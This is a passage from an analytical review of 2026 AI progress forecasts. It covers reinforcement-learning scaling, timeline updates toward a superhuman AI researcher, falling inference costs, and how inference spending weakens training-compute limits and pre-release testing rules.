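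Reinforcement learning could bring a different kind of slowdown, because its returns look weaker than those of inference. Labs could afford huge increases at first because they had spent so little on it, but once it is a large share of training compute, it can't grow much faster than the total. Ord equates a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute with a 100-fold increase in inference compute. At 4-fold growth a year, the 10,000-fold increase takes 6.6 years. A customer with enough money can pay for 100 times the inference immediately, so Ord expects most further gains from this kind of training to require longer and more expensive reasoning.

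Epoch AI replies that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast, and that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales. Ord's estimate does rest on only a few OpenAI models. Rapid progress in 2026 is evidence against an early slowdown, though it doesn't show how much of that progress came from reinforcement learning.

### Forecasts from late 2026

Forecasters have recently erred in both directions. Cotra's January forecast was too low. By autumn the best time horizon had reached about 40 hours, near the top of the range she expected for the end of the year.

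The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made the opposite error in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which Lifland and Kokotajlo later revised to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's final year, from fully automated coding to superintelligence, would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. Leaving aside any help from AI, they expected slower growth in training compute and staff to delay it further.

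The AI Futures Project's forecasts then moved earlier. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a lab would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

The largest change followed METR's report on Anthropic. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. A company with such a system would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI that could automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

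The group calculated from METR's figures that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Less than three months earlier, even in its most aggressive forecast, the group had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

| Method | Forecast for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
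| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can do | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| The group's full model, restricted to runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Most of these methods rely on data from one company, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The February date also becomes later if the model has to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May. At the low end of METR's range for Anthropic's overall pace, AI's contribution would be a speed-up of only about 1.2-fold, which would make the case for moving the forecast much weaker. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would change the main conclusions.

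Weak returns could push the forecast date back if AI improves more slowly at some part of research than at the rest. A superhuman AI researcher has to run experiments, but it also needs the judgement to choose problems and recognise useful results. If AI developed that judgement three years after the other abilities, it would reach the milestone three years later, although it could already be speeding up much of the work before then.

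In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects somewhat slower progress. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under", and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He argues that some people treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a possibility, and that a plan should also work if progress takes longer. He also reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

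Whitfill and colleagues' forecast, with dates in the 2030s, is still the clearest example of a much slower timeline. They disagree with the AI Futures Project less about current abilities than about whether AI researchers can keep progress going when compute grows more slowly. The slowdown they modelled is still more than a year away, so this part of their forecast cannot yet be checked.

### When ability depends on inference spending

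If progress depends heavily on inference, a dangerous ability can appear without a new model when someone runs an existing one with a larger budget. Those who can pay, such as governments, AI companies and wealthy criminal groups, will have it first. Others will get it as prices fall.

MIRI cites an Epoch AI estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. MIRI's own estimate for running Artificial Analysis' general index is 73-fold a year. At those rates, something that costs $1 million today would cost $1,000 in one to three years. The estimates come from benchmark questions, so prices for long autonomous attacks may fall at a different rate.

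Puzzle games are a recent example of how fast ability can spread. In September, Astra's run on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3 cost $26,000. In December, *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reported a score of 75.56 on the contest's public leaderboard for an open model that ran for nine hours on a single GPU. The two results come from different sets of games, and Frieder's system needed a lot of engineering, including additional training. Once someone has published a system like this, others can use it without repeating that work.

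The delay before prices fall also gives defenders some warning, but only if they test models with large budgets. A government institute that tests a model with a $1 million budget could discover a dangerous ability a year or more before most criminals could afford to use it.

Inference compute also weakens rules based on training compute. MIRI has proposed an international agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². These limits are meant to prevent anyone from building models above a certain level of ability, but a developer who stays below them can recover some of the lost ability with more inference compute.

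MIRI estimates that cutting training compute by a factor of 10 requires roughly 25 times as much inference compute. An earlier estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson was 10 to 100 times as much. In MIRI's GPQA Diamond example, the token counts differ by a factor of only 14. The smaller model probably also does less computation per token, so the actual increase in inference compute may be lower still.

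At MIRI's rate, a regulator who expects people to use 25 times the normal inference budget would have to set the training limit ten times lower to get the same protection. Matching a model with 1,000 times the training compute would take about 16,000 times the tokens, and performance would probably level off long before that. Training limits therefore still restrict capability, but they allow more of it than the training figure suggests.

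The exchange rate also varies by task. MIRI compared two open OpenAI models, one with nine times the training compute of the other. The larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained more on a customer-service test. Two models are too few to settle the question, but if hacking and research are more like scientific programming than customer service, small models will be poor substitutes for large ones on the tasks that matter most for dangerous autonomy.

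A developer can also use inference to create training data. It has a model reason at length about many problems, then trains a new model of similar size on the best answers. A rule that counts only the final training run would miss the compute used to generate those answers. MIRI found that the conditions for this process are in place, since models are getting smaller relative to their training compute and cheaper to run, but it couldn't tell from its data whether labs repeat the process to build successively better models.

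Inference creates similar problems for rules that require companies to test models before release. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model that beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. A company can limit access to its own model, but it can't withdraw an open one that others have downloaded. Better tools can also give a model abilities that its developer never tested, and anyone can copy a good set of tools once it is published.

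Goemans and colleagues want to keep testing models, but to measure what someone with given resources could get a model to do in a given time. They also recommend monitoring models after release and regulating the cloud companies that rent out computing power. Cloud monitoring would be most useful while a dangerous ability still requires a large, expensive run, because cloud companies can't monitor a run that fits on a single GPU someone owns.
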